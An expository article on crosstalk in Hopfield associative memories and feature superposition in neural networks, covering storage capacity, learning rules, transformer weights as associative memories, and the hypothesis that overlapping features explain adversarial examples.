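# Crosstalk in associative memories and the adversarial fragility of neural networks

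## Stored patterns, overlapping features and adversarial inputs

An associative memory recalls a stored item from a partial or corrupted version of it. It keeps all its items in one shared set of connections, so recalling one item also picks up small unwanted contributions from the others, which together are called crosstalk. Physicists have known fairly exactly since the 1980s how much crosstalk a memory can tolerate. Modern neural networks have a similar problem. They appear to represent far more properties of their inputs than they have internal dimensions, which forces the representations of those properties to overlap. Since 2022, several research groups have argued that this overlap helps explain why changing an image by an amount too small to see can make a network misclassify it.

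### Recall in a Hopfield network

The best-known associative memory comes from the physicist John Hopfield. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) gives the example of a memory that stores the full reference to a 1941 article by Kramers and Wannier. Given only "& Wannier, (1941)", the memory should return the whole entry, and ideally it should do so even if the name is misspelled as "Vannier". Hopfield's network uses the fragment as the starting state of a dynamical system, which then moves to the complete item, whereas a database would search its entries for the nearest match.

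The network consists of N units, each with a state sᵢ of +1 or −1. (Hopfield's own paper used 1 and 0.) A weight Jᵢⱼ connects each pair of units; the weights are symmetric, so Jᵢⱼ = Jⱼᵢ, and no unit connects to itself. A pattern ξ is a list of N values of +1 or −1, for instance the black and white pixels of a picture. To store P patterns, one sets each weight to

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢξⱼ, with the sum running over the P patterns.

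The weight between two units is positive if they agree in most stored patterns and negative if they mostly disagree. Recall updates one unit at a time. Each update adds up the states of all the other units, multiplied by their weights to unit i, to get the field hᵢ = Σ Jᵢⱼsⱼ, then sets the unit to the sign of that field. Recall stops when no unit changes any more.

A four-pixel picture illustrates this. The top two pixels are black (+1), the bottom two are white (−1), and the network stores only this pattern. The weight between two pixels is +¼ if they have the same colour in the stored pattern and −¼ if they have different colours. If the top left pixel is turned white, the top right pixel contributes +¼ to the top left pixel's field, and each of the two bottom pixels contributes (−¼)(−1) = +¼. The field is +¾, so the top left pixel turns black again. The other three pixels have fields that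 agree with their present colours, so they don't change.

The same rule works on larger pictures and with several patterns stored in the same weights. Caprioti, Haas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning About Learning*, stored the letters H and X in a 10 × 10 grid of units, and the network recovered each letter from a corrupted version of it. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, stored 18 random patterns in 400 units and flipped 28% of the bits of one of them. The overlap between the network's state and the original pattern then rose from 0.44 to 1. This overlap is the average of ξᵢsᵢ, which is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for an unrelated state.

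Recall always comes to rest, and Hopfield's proof of this uses a quantity borrowed from the physics of magnets, the energy:

E = −½ Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, with the sum running over all i ≠ j.

When unit i flips, the energy changes by 2sᵢhᵢ, where sᵢ is the old state. A unit flips only if its old state and its field have opposite signs, so the change is negative. In the four-pixel picture, the single flip takes the energy from 0 to −1.5. Because each flip lowers the energy and the network has finitely many states, the flipping must end. *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of the Nobel Prize that Hopfield shared with Geoffrey Hinton, compares this to a ball rolling through a landscape into the nearest valley. The floor of such a valley is called an attractor, a state to which the network returns after small disturbances. The starting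 states that lead there form its basin of attraction.

As Dehghani notes, the proof holds only if the weights are symmetric and the units update one at a time; if all units update together, the network can alternate forever between two states. The proof also guarantees only that the network reaches some valley, which may not belong to the pattern the user wanted, or to any stored pattern. One reason is crosstalk. When the weights store several patterns, the field on each unit has one part that pulls towards the target pattern and another that comes from the other patterns. Hopfield called the second part noise, and remarked that without it every stored pattern would be stable.

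### Features that share dimensions

In a network that labels images or continues a text, each layer turns the input into a vector of d numbers, the activations, and later layers work from that vector. The network has no list of patterns to recall, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat its activations as a sum of features. A feature is a property of the input, such as a dog's snout in a photograph or the fact that a text is in French, that the network represents as a direction in the space of activations. If feature j has direction vⱼ (of length 1) and is present with strength aⱼ, the activation vector is h = a₁v₁ + … + a_Mv_M. This is a hypothesis, supported by experiments in which pushing activations along such directions changes the output in the expected way. The word "feature" is still loosely defined, and Elhage and colleagues weigh three definitions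 without firmly committing to any.

To read off feature j, a later layer can project h onto vⱼ. It gets

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ), with the sum running over all i ≠ j.

Each term in the sum is interference from one other feature, and the whole sum is the crosstalk. If there are no more features than dimensions, all directions can be at right angles, in which case the sum is zero. With more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap. Superposition means that a network represents more than d features using overlapping directions, and each feature can still be read back approximately.

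The smallest case has two features on a single line. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), one feature points right and the other left, so the activation is the first feature's value minus the second's. A ReLU, a common network component that passes positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, recovers the first feature, and a second ReLU applied to the negated activation recovers the other. The scheme fails only when both features are present, because they then cancel and both look absent. If each feature is independently present on one input in 100, this happens on one input in 10,000. A network that used the line for only one feature and always treated the other as absent would be wrong on one input in 100.

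Three features fit in a plane at angles of 120°, with an overlap of −½ between each pair. When one feature is present with strength t, the three readouts are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero, so recovery is exact. When all three features are equally strong, their vectors add up to zero, and the input can't be distinguished from an empty one. Elhage and colleagues found that a small network with five features and two dimensions arranges the features as a pentagon when each is absent 90% of the time. Neighbours in the pentagon are 72° apart and overlap by about +0.31, which a ReLU doesn't remove, so the network has to subtract a threshold first. A threshold of 0.35 would block the interference from one active neighbour of strength 1, but not from two, which together contribute 0.62.

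Superposition is workable as long as features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any given input. A high dimension d also helps, because the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with d.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) point out that the last layer of a real network can have more outputs than dimensions. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions, and the language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) from 4,096. Such counts prove that some directions overlap, but Shi and colleagues caution that they do not prove that every feature can be read back.

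Nobody has a list of the features in the layers in between. Researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that is trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. There is some reason to doubt these estimates, because Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several of the usual tests.

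### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model errs, even though the right answer has not changed. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that hardly perceptible changes to an image could make a network misclassify it, and that the same change often caused errors in a second network trained on different data. Researchers usually limit either the largest change to any pixel or the overall length of the change as a vector, and they call this limit ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the output of the classifier GoogLeNet with pixel changes the size of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

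An attacker who has the network's weights can compute the gradient of its loss, the number that measures how wrong its answer is. The gradient shows, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the error. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step of size ε in the harmful direction on all pixels at once. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual choice, takes many smaller steps:

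1. Start from a random point within the size limit around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient and move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull any pixel that has gone beyond the limit back to it.
4. Repeat, typically for some dozens of steps, then start again from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes projected gradient descent (PGD) as the standard benchmark attack. Stevinson and colleagues run it with 50 steps and five starts.

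The standard measure of defence is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the limit. A better attack can only lower this figure. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence, though not proof, that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. They also trained networks on PGD's output, a method known as adversarial training. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, reached a robust accuracy of 46%.

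A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Adversarial images are defined by a limit on how much the original image is changed, but this limit does not apply to jailbreaks, which can be long and obviously strange texts.

### The crosstalk account in six premises

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition gives attackers an opening. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, and Stevinson and colleagues have since turned the suggestion into a fuller theory. Set out as an argument, it runs as follows:

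1. Networks store features in overlapping directions.
2. Overlap causes interference: an active feature shifts the readouts of the features it overlaps with.
3. On ordinary inputs the crosstalk is small enough to ignore, because few features are active at once and thresholds filter out what remains.
4. An attacker can line the crosstalk up, with a small change to the input that makes many contributions push one readout in the same direction.
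5. Attacks on real networks succeed in this way.
6. So a network with less overlap, or with sparser representations, would be more robust.

Premise 2 is geometry and needs no experiment. Premise 4 looks like arithmetic too, since a thousand contributions of 0.0002 each are negligible individually but add up to 0.2 if they share a sign. Gorton and Lewis write that an attacker can make the sum "arbitrarily large", but that holds only if the attacker can set the features directly and without limit. A real attacker can only change pixels, within a limit, and the layers between the pixels and the features determine whether a small change in pixels can activate enough of the right features.

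Premise 5 is the most open to doubt. Even when a network is full of superposition, an attack on it can succeed for another reason. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled linear classifiers, which have no hidden layer where features could share dimensions.

The word "sparser" raises a separate difficulty for premise 6. An input with fewer active features has less crosstalk. But sparsity also makes superposition more useful, and in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, training packed more features into the same space as the features became rarer. Sparsity could therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the amount of overlap stays fixed.

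These premises are used to support a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that crosstalk between overlapping features can by itself make a network easy to attack. Stevinson and colleagues defend this claim, calling superposition a "sufficient (though not necessary)" condition. One clean demonstration in an artificial network would establish it. The strong claim is that crosstalk is the main cause of adversarial examples in deployed models. Gorton and Lewis write that superposition may be a major factor "or even the primary cause", but concede that they cannot vary superposition in a real model and measure the effect on its robustness. Elhage and colleagues were more hesitant and noted that compelling theories explain adversarial examples without superposition.

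The strong claim holds only if premise 5 is true across ordinary trained networks and the rival explanations account for less of the fragility. Premise 6, the practical promise of the account, depends more on the strong claim than on the weak one. If overlap is only one of several causes of fragility, an engineer could remove all the overlap and PGD could still defeat the network.

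## Crosstalk and retrieval errors in the Hopfield network

A unit in a Hopfield network takes the wrong value when the crosstalk on it outweighs the signal from the pattern being recalled. For random patterns, a few lines of algebra are enough to calculate how often this happens. It is harder to determine how many patterns a network can store. Published figures for a network of 1,000 units range from about 36 to 2,000 because they assume different standards of success and different rules for setting the weights.

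### Signal and crosstalk

Number the stored patterns from 1 to P and write ξᵢ^μ for the value of pattern μ at unit i. Researchers call Hopfield's storage rule the Hebbian rule, after the psychologist Donald Hebb. Suppose that the network is already in pattern 1, so that sⱼ = ξⱼ^1. The field on unit i is then

hᵢ = (1/N) Σ_μ Σ_j ξᵢ^μ ξⱼ^μ ξⱼ^1, with j running over all units except i.

In the part of the sum that belongs to pattern 1, ξⱼ^1 multiplies itself, which gives 1 for each of the N − 1 other units. That part therefore comes to ξᵢ^1 (N − 1)/N, or practically ξᵢ^1. This is the signal. The other patterns supply the crosstalk:

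hᵢ ≈ ξᵢ^1 + (1/N) Σ_μ Σ_j ξᵢ^μ ξⱼ^μ ξⱼ^1, with μ now running from 2 to P.

Multiplying both sides by ξᵢ^1 makes the signal +1 for every unit, whatever its correct state. The result is the unit's margin, and the unit keeps its correct state as long as the margin is positive. Sarup and Seok (2017), in *Dynamic Capacity Estimation in Hopfield Networks*, point out that crosstalk can be constructive as well as destructive. About half the time, it has the same sign as the correct bit and reinforces it. It causes an error only when it has the opposite sign and its magnitude is greater than 1.

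The crosstalk is a double sum of (P − 1)(N − 1) terms, each equal to +1/N or −1/N. If every bit of every pattern is an independent coin toss, the signs of these terms are also independent, so the sum behaves like a random walk with mean zero. Each term has variance 1/N², so the total variance is (P − 1)(N − 1)/N², which for large networks is approximately P/N, the load α.

With so many small independent terms, the crosstalk has nearly a normal distribution with standard deviation √α. The probability that it pushes a given bit below zero is

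Φ(−1/√α),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

With N = 1,000 and P = 100, two random patterns typically overlap by about 0.03, so each of the 99 other patterns shifts the field by about that much. The shifts have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.32. An error requires a sum more than three times as large, which happens for about 0.0008 of the bits, or less than one bit per pattern. Doubling P to 200 raises the standard deviation to 0.45 and makes errors 16 times as frequent, at about 0.013 of the bits, or 13 per pattern.

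The same reasoning applies to a corrupted starting state. If the state has overlap m with the target, the signal is m instead of 1, while the crosstalk keeps roughly the same variance as long as the corruption is random. The error rate after one update becomes Φ(−m/√α). In Dehghani's example of 18 patterns in 400 units, m is 0.44 and √α is 0.21. If all units updated at once, the formula predicts that the share of wrong bits would fall from 28% to about 2%, so the next update would start with a much stronger signal.

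### How errors enlarge the crosstalk

The error rate given by the one-step formula rises smoothly with the load, with no capacity limit. At α = 0.138 it is only 0.36%, yet Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, found that recall breaks down at this load. The formula describes only a single update from a perfect starting state. Recall continues after that update, and the first wrong bits change the fields on all the other units.

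Wrong bits can lead to further errors. They weaken the signal, because the state no longer matches the target completely. They also strengthen the crosstalk, because they are not random. A unit flips when crosstalk from the other patterns pushes it, so its new state matches those patterns better and adds to their crosstalk on other units.

Amit and colleagues calculated where this process ends, using the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered magnets. At zero temperature, which here means that units always follow the sign of their fields, they obtained three equations:

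m = erf(m/√(2αr))

C = √(2/(παr)) · exp(−m²/(2αr))

r = 1/(1 − C)²

Here m is the overlap between the target and the network's final state. Since erf(x) = 2Φ(x√2) − 1, the first equation implies that the fraction of wrong bits is Φ(−m/√(αr)). This is the one-step error rate with a signal of m instead of 1 and a crosstalk variance of αr instead of α.

Therefore, r is the factor by which feedback increases the variance of the crosstalk. It is also the network state's average squared overlap with the non-target patterns, divided by the value for an unrelated state.

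C is the change in the units' average state per unit of a small extra field applied to all of them. Such a field can flip only units whose own fields are already close to zero, so C contains the height of the normal curve at zero field.

The third equation accounts for feedback. A push from one of the other patterns raises the state's overlap with that pattern by a fraction C, the larger overlap adds to the push, and so on. The total push is 1 + C + C² + … = 1/(1 − C) times the original, which multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − C)².

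The limit comes out of these equations with a little algebra. Writing y for m/√(2αr) reduces them to one:

√(2α) = erf(y)/y − (2/√π) exp(−y²).

The right-hand side has a maximum of about 0.525, near y = 1.51. So a solution with nonzero m exists only if α is at most 0.525²/2 ≈ 0.138. At higher loads the only solution is m = 0, a state with no substantial overlap with any stored pattern.

Solving the equations at particular loads shows that the feedback sets in abruptly. At α = 0.1 it adds only about 4% to the variance and raises the share of wrong bits from 0.08% to 0.10%. At the limit, r is nearly 1.5, so the feedback adds almost 50% to the variance. The overlap is then 0.967, which Amit and colleagues give as 1.5% of bits wrong, several times the one-step figure. Beyond the limit, the network loses nearly all the stored patterns, including those it could have retrieved at a lower load.

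The growth of the crosstalk matters far more here than the loss of signal. If r stayed at 1, errors would weaken the signal but not line up with other patterns. The first equation would then have a solution with m above zero for α below 2/π (about 0.64), and the overlap would fall gradually to zero as α approached that limit instead of collapsing.

The replica method is not rigorous, and the three equations rest on a simplifying symmetry that fails at zero temperature. The error seems tiny, since Dehghani cites corrected calculations that move the limit from 0.1379 to 0.1382. The breakdown is less sharp in finite networks. Rigorous proofs cover only smaller loads. *Convergence Results in an Associative Memory Model* (Komlos and Paturi, 1988) cites a proof by Newman that a barrier of higher energy surrounds each stored pattern at loads up to 0.056.

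### Different standards of successful recall

In the mid-1980s, researchers disagreed about how many patterns the network could store. Hopfield had estimated from simulations that it could hold about 0.15N. Others had proved that the stored patterns are exactly stable only if there are fewer than N/(2 ln N) of them, a fraction of N that shrinks toward zero as the network grows. Amit and colleagues showed that both results were right, because Hopfield's estimate allowed for a few wrong bits and the proof required every bit to be correct.

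At low loads the expected number of wrong bits in a recalled pattern is approximately

N √(α/2π) exp(−1/(2α)).

If the load stays fixed while the network grows, the share of wrong bits stays the same, so their number grows in proportion to N. At α = 0.1, a network of a million units would recall each pattern with about a thousand wrong bits. To recall patterns with no wrong bits, the exponential has to shrink at least as fast as 1/N, which requires α below 1/(2 ln N).

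McEliece, Posner and colleagues (1987) used methods from coding theory in *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* to find a limit of N/(2 ln N) patterns if most must be exactly recoverable and N/(4 ln N) if all must be. The second limit is half the first because recovering every pattern requires all N × P bits to be right, so the error rate per bit has to fall roughly as 1/N².

| Standard of success under the Hebbian rule | Maximum number of patterns | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
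|---|---|---|---|
| Every pattern exactly recoverable | N/(4 ln N) | 36 | 18,100 |
| Most patterns exactly recoverable | N/(2 ln N) | 72 | 36,200 |
| Recalled states have the lowest energy of all | 0.051N | 51 | 51,000 |
| Recall with up to about 1.5% of bits wrong | 0.138N | 138 | 138,000 |

The third standard comes from Amit and colleagues. When the network stores between 0.051N and 0.138N patterns, the states with the lowest energy resemble no single stored pattern. But there are still local energy minima near the stored patterns, and a network that starts close enough to one will stop there.

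The formulas with logarithms are exact only in the limit of very large networks. In simulations by Sarup and Seok, N/(4 ln N) was only 52% of the number of patterns that a network of 1,000 units could recall perfectly, and 54% of the number for 10,000 units. Part of the gap comes from the square root in front of the exponential, which the formula leaves out.

All of this assumes that the network starts in or near the stored pattern. If a share δ of the bits is wrong at the start, the signal falls to 1 − 2δ, and the limit for perfect recall in a single update is multiplied by (1 − 2δ)². By this formula, a network of 1,000 units can hold about 9 patterns instead of 36 if it has to repair 25% of the bits in one step.

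### Crosstalk under other learning rules

The Hebbian rule adds up the patterns without regard to how they overlap, and other choices of weights produce less crosstalk. The coding of the states also matters. In Hopfield's original coding with 0 and 1, units at 0 contribute nothing to a field. Weisbuch and Fogelman-Soulié (1985), in *Scaling laws for the attractors of Hopfield networks*, calculated that this halves both the signal and the variance of the crosstalk, so the signal is weaker relative to the crosstalk's standard deviation. Replacing 0 by −1 nearly doubled the number of stable patterns in their theory and in simulations with 50 to 500 units.

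A different rule removes the crosstalk altogether. Personnaz, Guyon and Dreyfus introduced it in *Information storage and retrieval in spin-glass like neural networks* (1985), and it is now known as the pseudo-inverse rule. It starts from the table O of overlaps between the stored patterns, in which O^μν is the overlap of pattern μ with pattern ν. The weights are

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ_μ Σ_ν ξᵢ^μ (O⁻¹)^μν ξⱼ^ν,

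where O⁻¹ is the inverse of the table. Two patterns with an overlap of 0.5 show what the inverse does. When the network is in pattern 1, its overlaps with the two patterns are 1 and 0.5. The Hebbian rule passes these numbers on unchanged, so the field is pattern 1 plus half of pattern 2. The inverse table has 4/3 on the diagonal and −2/3 elsewhere. It turns the overlaps into (4/3)(1) − (2/3)(0.5) = 1 for pattern 1 and −(2/3)(1) + (4/3)(0.5) = 0 for pattern 2. The field is then exactly pattern 1.

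This works for any set of linearly independent patterns, meaning that no pattern is a weighted sum of the others. Such a set can contain at most N patterns. In *Associative recall of memory without errors*, Kanter and Sompolinsky (1987) describe the energy of such a network as the squared distance between its state and the subspace spanned by the patterns. A drawback of the pseudo-inverse rule is that storing one more pattern can change every weight, because each weight depends on the overlaps among all the patterns, whereas a Hebbian weight depends only on the two units it connects.

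Eliminating crosstalk on the stored patterns also does not guarantee error correction. As P approaches N, the subspace spanned by the patterns fills the whole space of states. At P = N, the weights copy each unit's state back to itself, so every state is stable and the network cannot correct any errors.

Gardner (1987) calculated the largest number of patterns that any choice of weights could make stable. For random patterns this number is 2N, provided that N is large and the weights need not be symmetric. Without the symmetry requirement, each unit's N weights can be chosen separately, and they must give the unit the right sign on all P patterns. Every added pattern rules out some choices of weights, and near 2N patterns none are left.

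Gardner's calculation also shows what a safety margin costs. Scale the weights into each unit so that their squares add up to 1, and require every stored bit to have a margin of at least Δ. The maximum load then satisfies

1/α = ∫ (t + Δ)² φ(t) dt, integrated from −Δ to infinity,

where φ is the standard normal density. With no margin the integral is ½, which gives α = 2. With Δ = 1, about the size of the field that an unrelated state would produce, the maximum load falls to roughly 0.52.

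Stojnic (2013) notes in *Another look at the Gardner problem* that mathematicians have since proved many of the results that Gardner originally derived with the replica method. Mézard (1989) writes in *The space of interactions in neural networks* that good algorithms can reach the bound.

Krauth and Mézard (1987), in *Learning algorithms with optimal stability in neural networks*, offered two such algorithms and a geometric way to compare the rules. If we flip the sign of every pattern in which a given unit should be −1, the unit is right on all patterns when its weight vector makes an acute angle with each of the resulting vectors. The Hebbian rule points the weight vector toward the centre of these vectors, which may leave an outlying one at an obtuse angle. The pseudo-inverse rule finds a direction that makes the same angle with all of them. The best direction is the axis of the narrowest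 cone that encloses them, because it keeps the worst-placed pattern as far from failure as possible. In their simulations with 40 patterns in 80 units, a network with optimized weights could correct about three wrong bits in one update, whichever bits they were.

### Correlated patterns

The Hebbian estimates assume that overlaps between patterns are as likely to be positive as negative, which is seldom true of real data. Suppose that each bit is +1 with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5. The average bit is then 0.4, and two patterns overlap by 0.4² = 0.16 on average. Each additional pattern therefore shifts the average field by 0.16 × 0.4 = 0.064 towards +1. These shifts add up instead of cancelling, so sixteen of them exceed the signal of 1 and flip the units that should be −1. Adding units does not help, because the shift does not depend on N.

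Subtracting the average from every pattern before storing it solves this problem, but other correlations are harder to remove. Weisbuch and Fogelman-Soulié mention an earlier attempt to store images of letters, in which neighbouring pixels tend to have the same value. The network retrieved fewer of them than the formulas for random patterns predict.

In a more extreme example, Chaudhry, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2023, *Long Sequence Hopfield Memory*) stored 200,000 frames of moving handwritten digits in networks of 784 units, with weights that lead from each frame to the next. A sequence version of the Hebbian rule could not recall any part of any frame. Networks that responded more steeply to overlap also failed until the response was extremely steep, even though they had ample capacity for random patterns.

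The pseudo-inverse rule requires only that the patterns be linearly independent, so it can store strongly correlated patterns exactly. However, it becomes sensitive to small changes in the cue when patterns are nearly alike. For example, suppose two patterns overlap by 0.98. If the cue's overlap with the first pattern stays fixed, changing its overlap with the second by 0.01 changes the second pattern's contribution to the field by about 0.25.

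Gardner found that, with the best possible weights, correlation of the simple kind in the first example raises capacity. If a unit is +1 in most patterns, a constant input pushing it towards +1 makes it right most of the time, so the other weights have less to correct. Sparse patterns, in which few units are active, are an extreme case of this imbalance. The harm that correlated patterns do in a Hopfield network therefore comes largely from the Hebbian rule.

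### Random errors and typical patterns

The capacity results hold for nearly every set of random patterns, but not for all possible sets. Komlos and Paturi note that for any network of at least four units, there are four patterns, all far from one another, that no choice of weights can make stable at the same time.

Most of the results on error correction also concern random errors. With fewer than N/(4 ln N) patterns, a Hopfield network can correct most sets of errors, even if they affect a large share of its bits. For deliberately chosen errors, Komlos and Paturi could guarantee correction only up to 2.4% of the bits, and they note that no guarantee can come close to half. Simulations cannot settle how much damage chosen errors do, because there are too many combinations of wrong bits to try. The error rate Φ(−1/√α) depends on thousands of small contributions having independent signs, so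 it does not limit the crosstalk that deliberately chosen errors can produce.

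## How far superposed features behave like stored patterns

In a Hopfield network, all the patterns share one set of weights. In a trained network, many input-output pairs share a weight matrix, and all the active features of an input share an activation vector. Both kinds of sharing produce crosstalk, and both readouts have the same form as the field on a Hopfield unit, which is a signal plus a sum weighted by overlaps. But several of the best-known results about Hopfield networks also depend on random patterns or repeated updates, and these are harder to apply to trained networks.

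### Crosstalk in weights and in activations

Suppose that a matrix W should turn each of n input vectors x₁, …, xₙ into its own output vector, y₁, …, yₙ. In a language model, one input might stand for "France" and its output for "Paris". All the vectors have d numbers and length 1. The simplest rule adds up one matrix for each pair:

W = Σ yₖxₖᵀ, with the sum running over the n pairs.

The outer product yₖxₖᵀ is the matrix that has the r-th number of yₖ times the c-th number of xₖ in row r and column c. If every output equals its input, this is the Hebbian rule, apart from scaling and self-connections. For input xᵢ, the matrix produces Wxᵢ = Σ yₖ(xₖ·xᵢ), and the score of the right output is

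yᵢ·Wxᵢ = 1 + Σ (yᵢ·yₖ)(xₖ·xᵢ), with k running over all pairs except i.

Each term in the sum multiplies two overlaps, one between outputs and one between inputs. Random directions overlap by about 1/√d, so each term is about 1/d in size. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) derives a standard deviation of √n/d for the sum of n such terms with random signs.

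In an activation vector, the readout of feature i is aᵢ + Σ aⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ). Here each crosstalk term contains only one overlap, and absent features contribute nothing. If k features are active with strength 1 and their directions are random, the crosstalk has a standard deviation of about √(k/d).

| | Hopfield network | Weight matrix | Activation vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| What overlaps | P patterns of N bits | n input-output pairs in d dimensions | k active features in d dimensions |
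| Signal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the crosstalk (random directions) | √(P/N) | √n/d | √(k/d) |
| What determines the amount | Everything stored | Everything stored | The features active on this input |

Both kinds of crosstalk occur whenever an activation vector with several active features passes through a weight matrix. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) points out that such a matrix acts on each feature separately and returns the sum of the outputs, plus noise. With n = 10,000 stored pairs in d = 1,000 dimensions, a single input produces crosstalk with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the strongest wrong output scores about 0.4, well below the right one at 1. If the input is the sum of ten stored inputs, the variance rises to about 10n/d² + 20/d, or 0.12, and the strongest wrong output scores about 1.3, more than a typical right one.

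In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) argue that when two layers both hold their features in superposition, the connections between those features overlap too, because they have to pass through fewer dimensions than there are features. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the overlap vᵢ·vⱼ is both the interference between two features and the effective weight from one to the other. Olah and colleagues call the unwanted connections interference weights and mention a hypothesis that these weights are one cause of adversarial examples.

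### Transformer weights as associative memories

Most current language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in a text, and feedforward layers process each position separately. Bietti and colleagues proposed that the weight matrices in both kinds of layer act as associative memories, and they gave a reason why training should produce such memories. Each token has an input embedding and an output embedding, both of which are vectors. If the embeddings stay fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix W is a sum of outer products of output and input embeddings, each weighted by the difference between the predicted and actual probability of that output. W therefore equals its starting value plus a weighted sum of outer products after any number of training steps.

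To test this, they trained a simplified two-layer transformer on sequences with Shakespeare's letter statistics, except that certain letters were followed by a different letter in each sequence. They froze the embeddings and several matrices at random values. The remaining matrices came to behave much like the memories the theory prescribed.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that a d × d associative memory matrix can store a number of input-output pairs proportional to its d² weights, up to logarithmic factors. A two-layer feedforward network also stores pairs in proportion to its weights. The matrix needs overlapping inputs to reach this capacity, since with orthogonal ones the limit is d pairs. They also constructed a one-layer transformer that finds a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and returns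 the matching answer. It can answer every question correctly if either its attention layer or its feedforward layer has roughly as many weights as there are facts.

A Hopfield network stores a number of patterns proportional to N, not N², and the difference comes from the readout. In *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025) compare the squared length of the entire noise vector with that of the right output and get a ratio of n/d, which is the load of a Hopfield network. This ratio is relevant to a Hopfield network because it has to get every component right. A language model only has to rank the outputs in a fixed vocabulary, and each output's score picks up only the noise along that output's direction. That is about 1/d of the total noise, so the ratio becomes n/d².

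Zhong and colleagues also calculate how the layer type changes the noise. In a feedforward layer, a ReLU removes the contributions of the stored inputs that overlap negatively with the current one. These are about half of the stored inputs, so the ratio halves to n/(2d). Attention suppresses the noise far more strongly because it weights each stored item by an exponential function of its overlap with the current input.

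The exact capacity of a single matrix depends on the highest-scoring wrong output. When the scores of n wrong outputs have a standard deviation of √n/d, the highest is about √(2n ln n)/d. Setting this equal to the signal of 1 gives d² = 2n ln n. Barnfield and colleagues proved that this is the limit for large sets of random pairs. A matrix that retrieves every pair almost certainly exists if d² is above this limit by any fixed percentage, and almost certainly doesn't if d² is below it by any fixed percentage. The plain sum of outer products requires d² = 8n ln n, because the right output's score also fluctuates and at least one of the n inputs is likely to have both a low right score and a high wrong one.

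For d = 1,000, these formulas give about 46,500 pairs for the best matrix and 13,200 for the plain sum, although networks of practical size can store somewhat more. A Hopfield network of 1,000 units has about as many weights as either matrix but holds only 138 patterns. However, each of those patterns has 1,000 bits, whereas choosing one of 13,200 outputs takes fewer than 14 bits. The two Hebbian memories therefore differ by less than a third in total bits, with about 138,000 for the Hopfield network and 181,000 for the plain sum.

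*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) examines how the best matrix outperforms the Hebbian one. The Hebbian rule gives some pairs far more margin than they need and others too little. The best matrix leaves the wrong scores about as spread out as the Hebbian rule does, but brings nearly all the right scores to just above the highest wrong score. A memory filled close to its limit therefore recalls everything correctly, but by a small margin.

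These capacity results concern idealized memories with random embeddings. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) measures interference directly in a complete trained transformer. The model has 2.9 million parameters and passes information between its parts through only 256 dimensions. The researchers multiplied out its matrices to get the effective weight between every pair of tokens or estimated features, about 331 million weights. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any output is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

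That weight had little effect, because other parts of the model nearly always outweighed it. Removing the 70% of effective weights with the smallest effect increased the model's loss by only about 0.01, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. The most effective helpful weight of each type had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. This is good evidence for premise 3, that crosstalk is small on ordinary inputs, at least in a model of this size. The measurements are averages over ordinary text, so they don't show how large an effect the same weights could have on an input chosen to activate them.

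### Learned directions and random directions

The standard deviations in the table assume random directions, and training cannot reduce the average overlap much below what random directions give. A classical bound, which Shi and colleagues review, states that the squared overlaps among M directions of length 1 in d dimensions add up to at least M(M − d)/d, counting each pair twice. For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the mean squared overlap is therefore at least 0.0009, compared with 0.001 for random directions. Training can, however, influence which features overlap and whether their overlaps are positive or negative.

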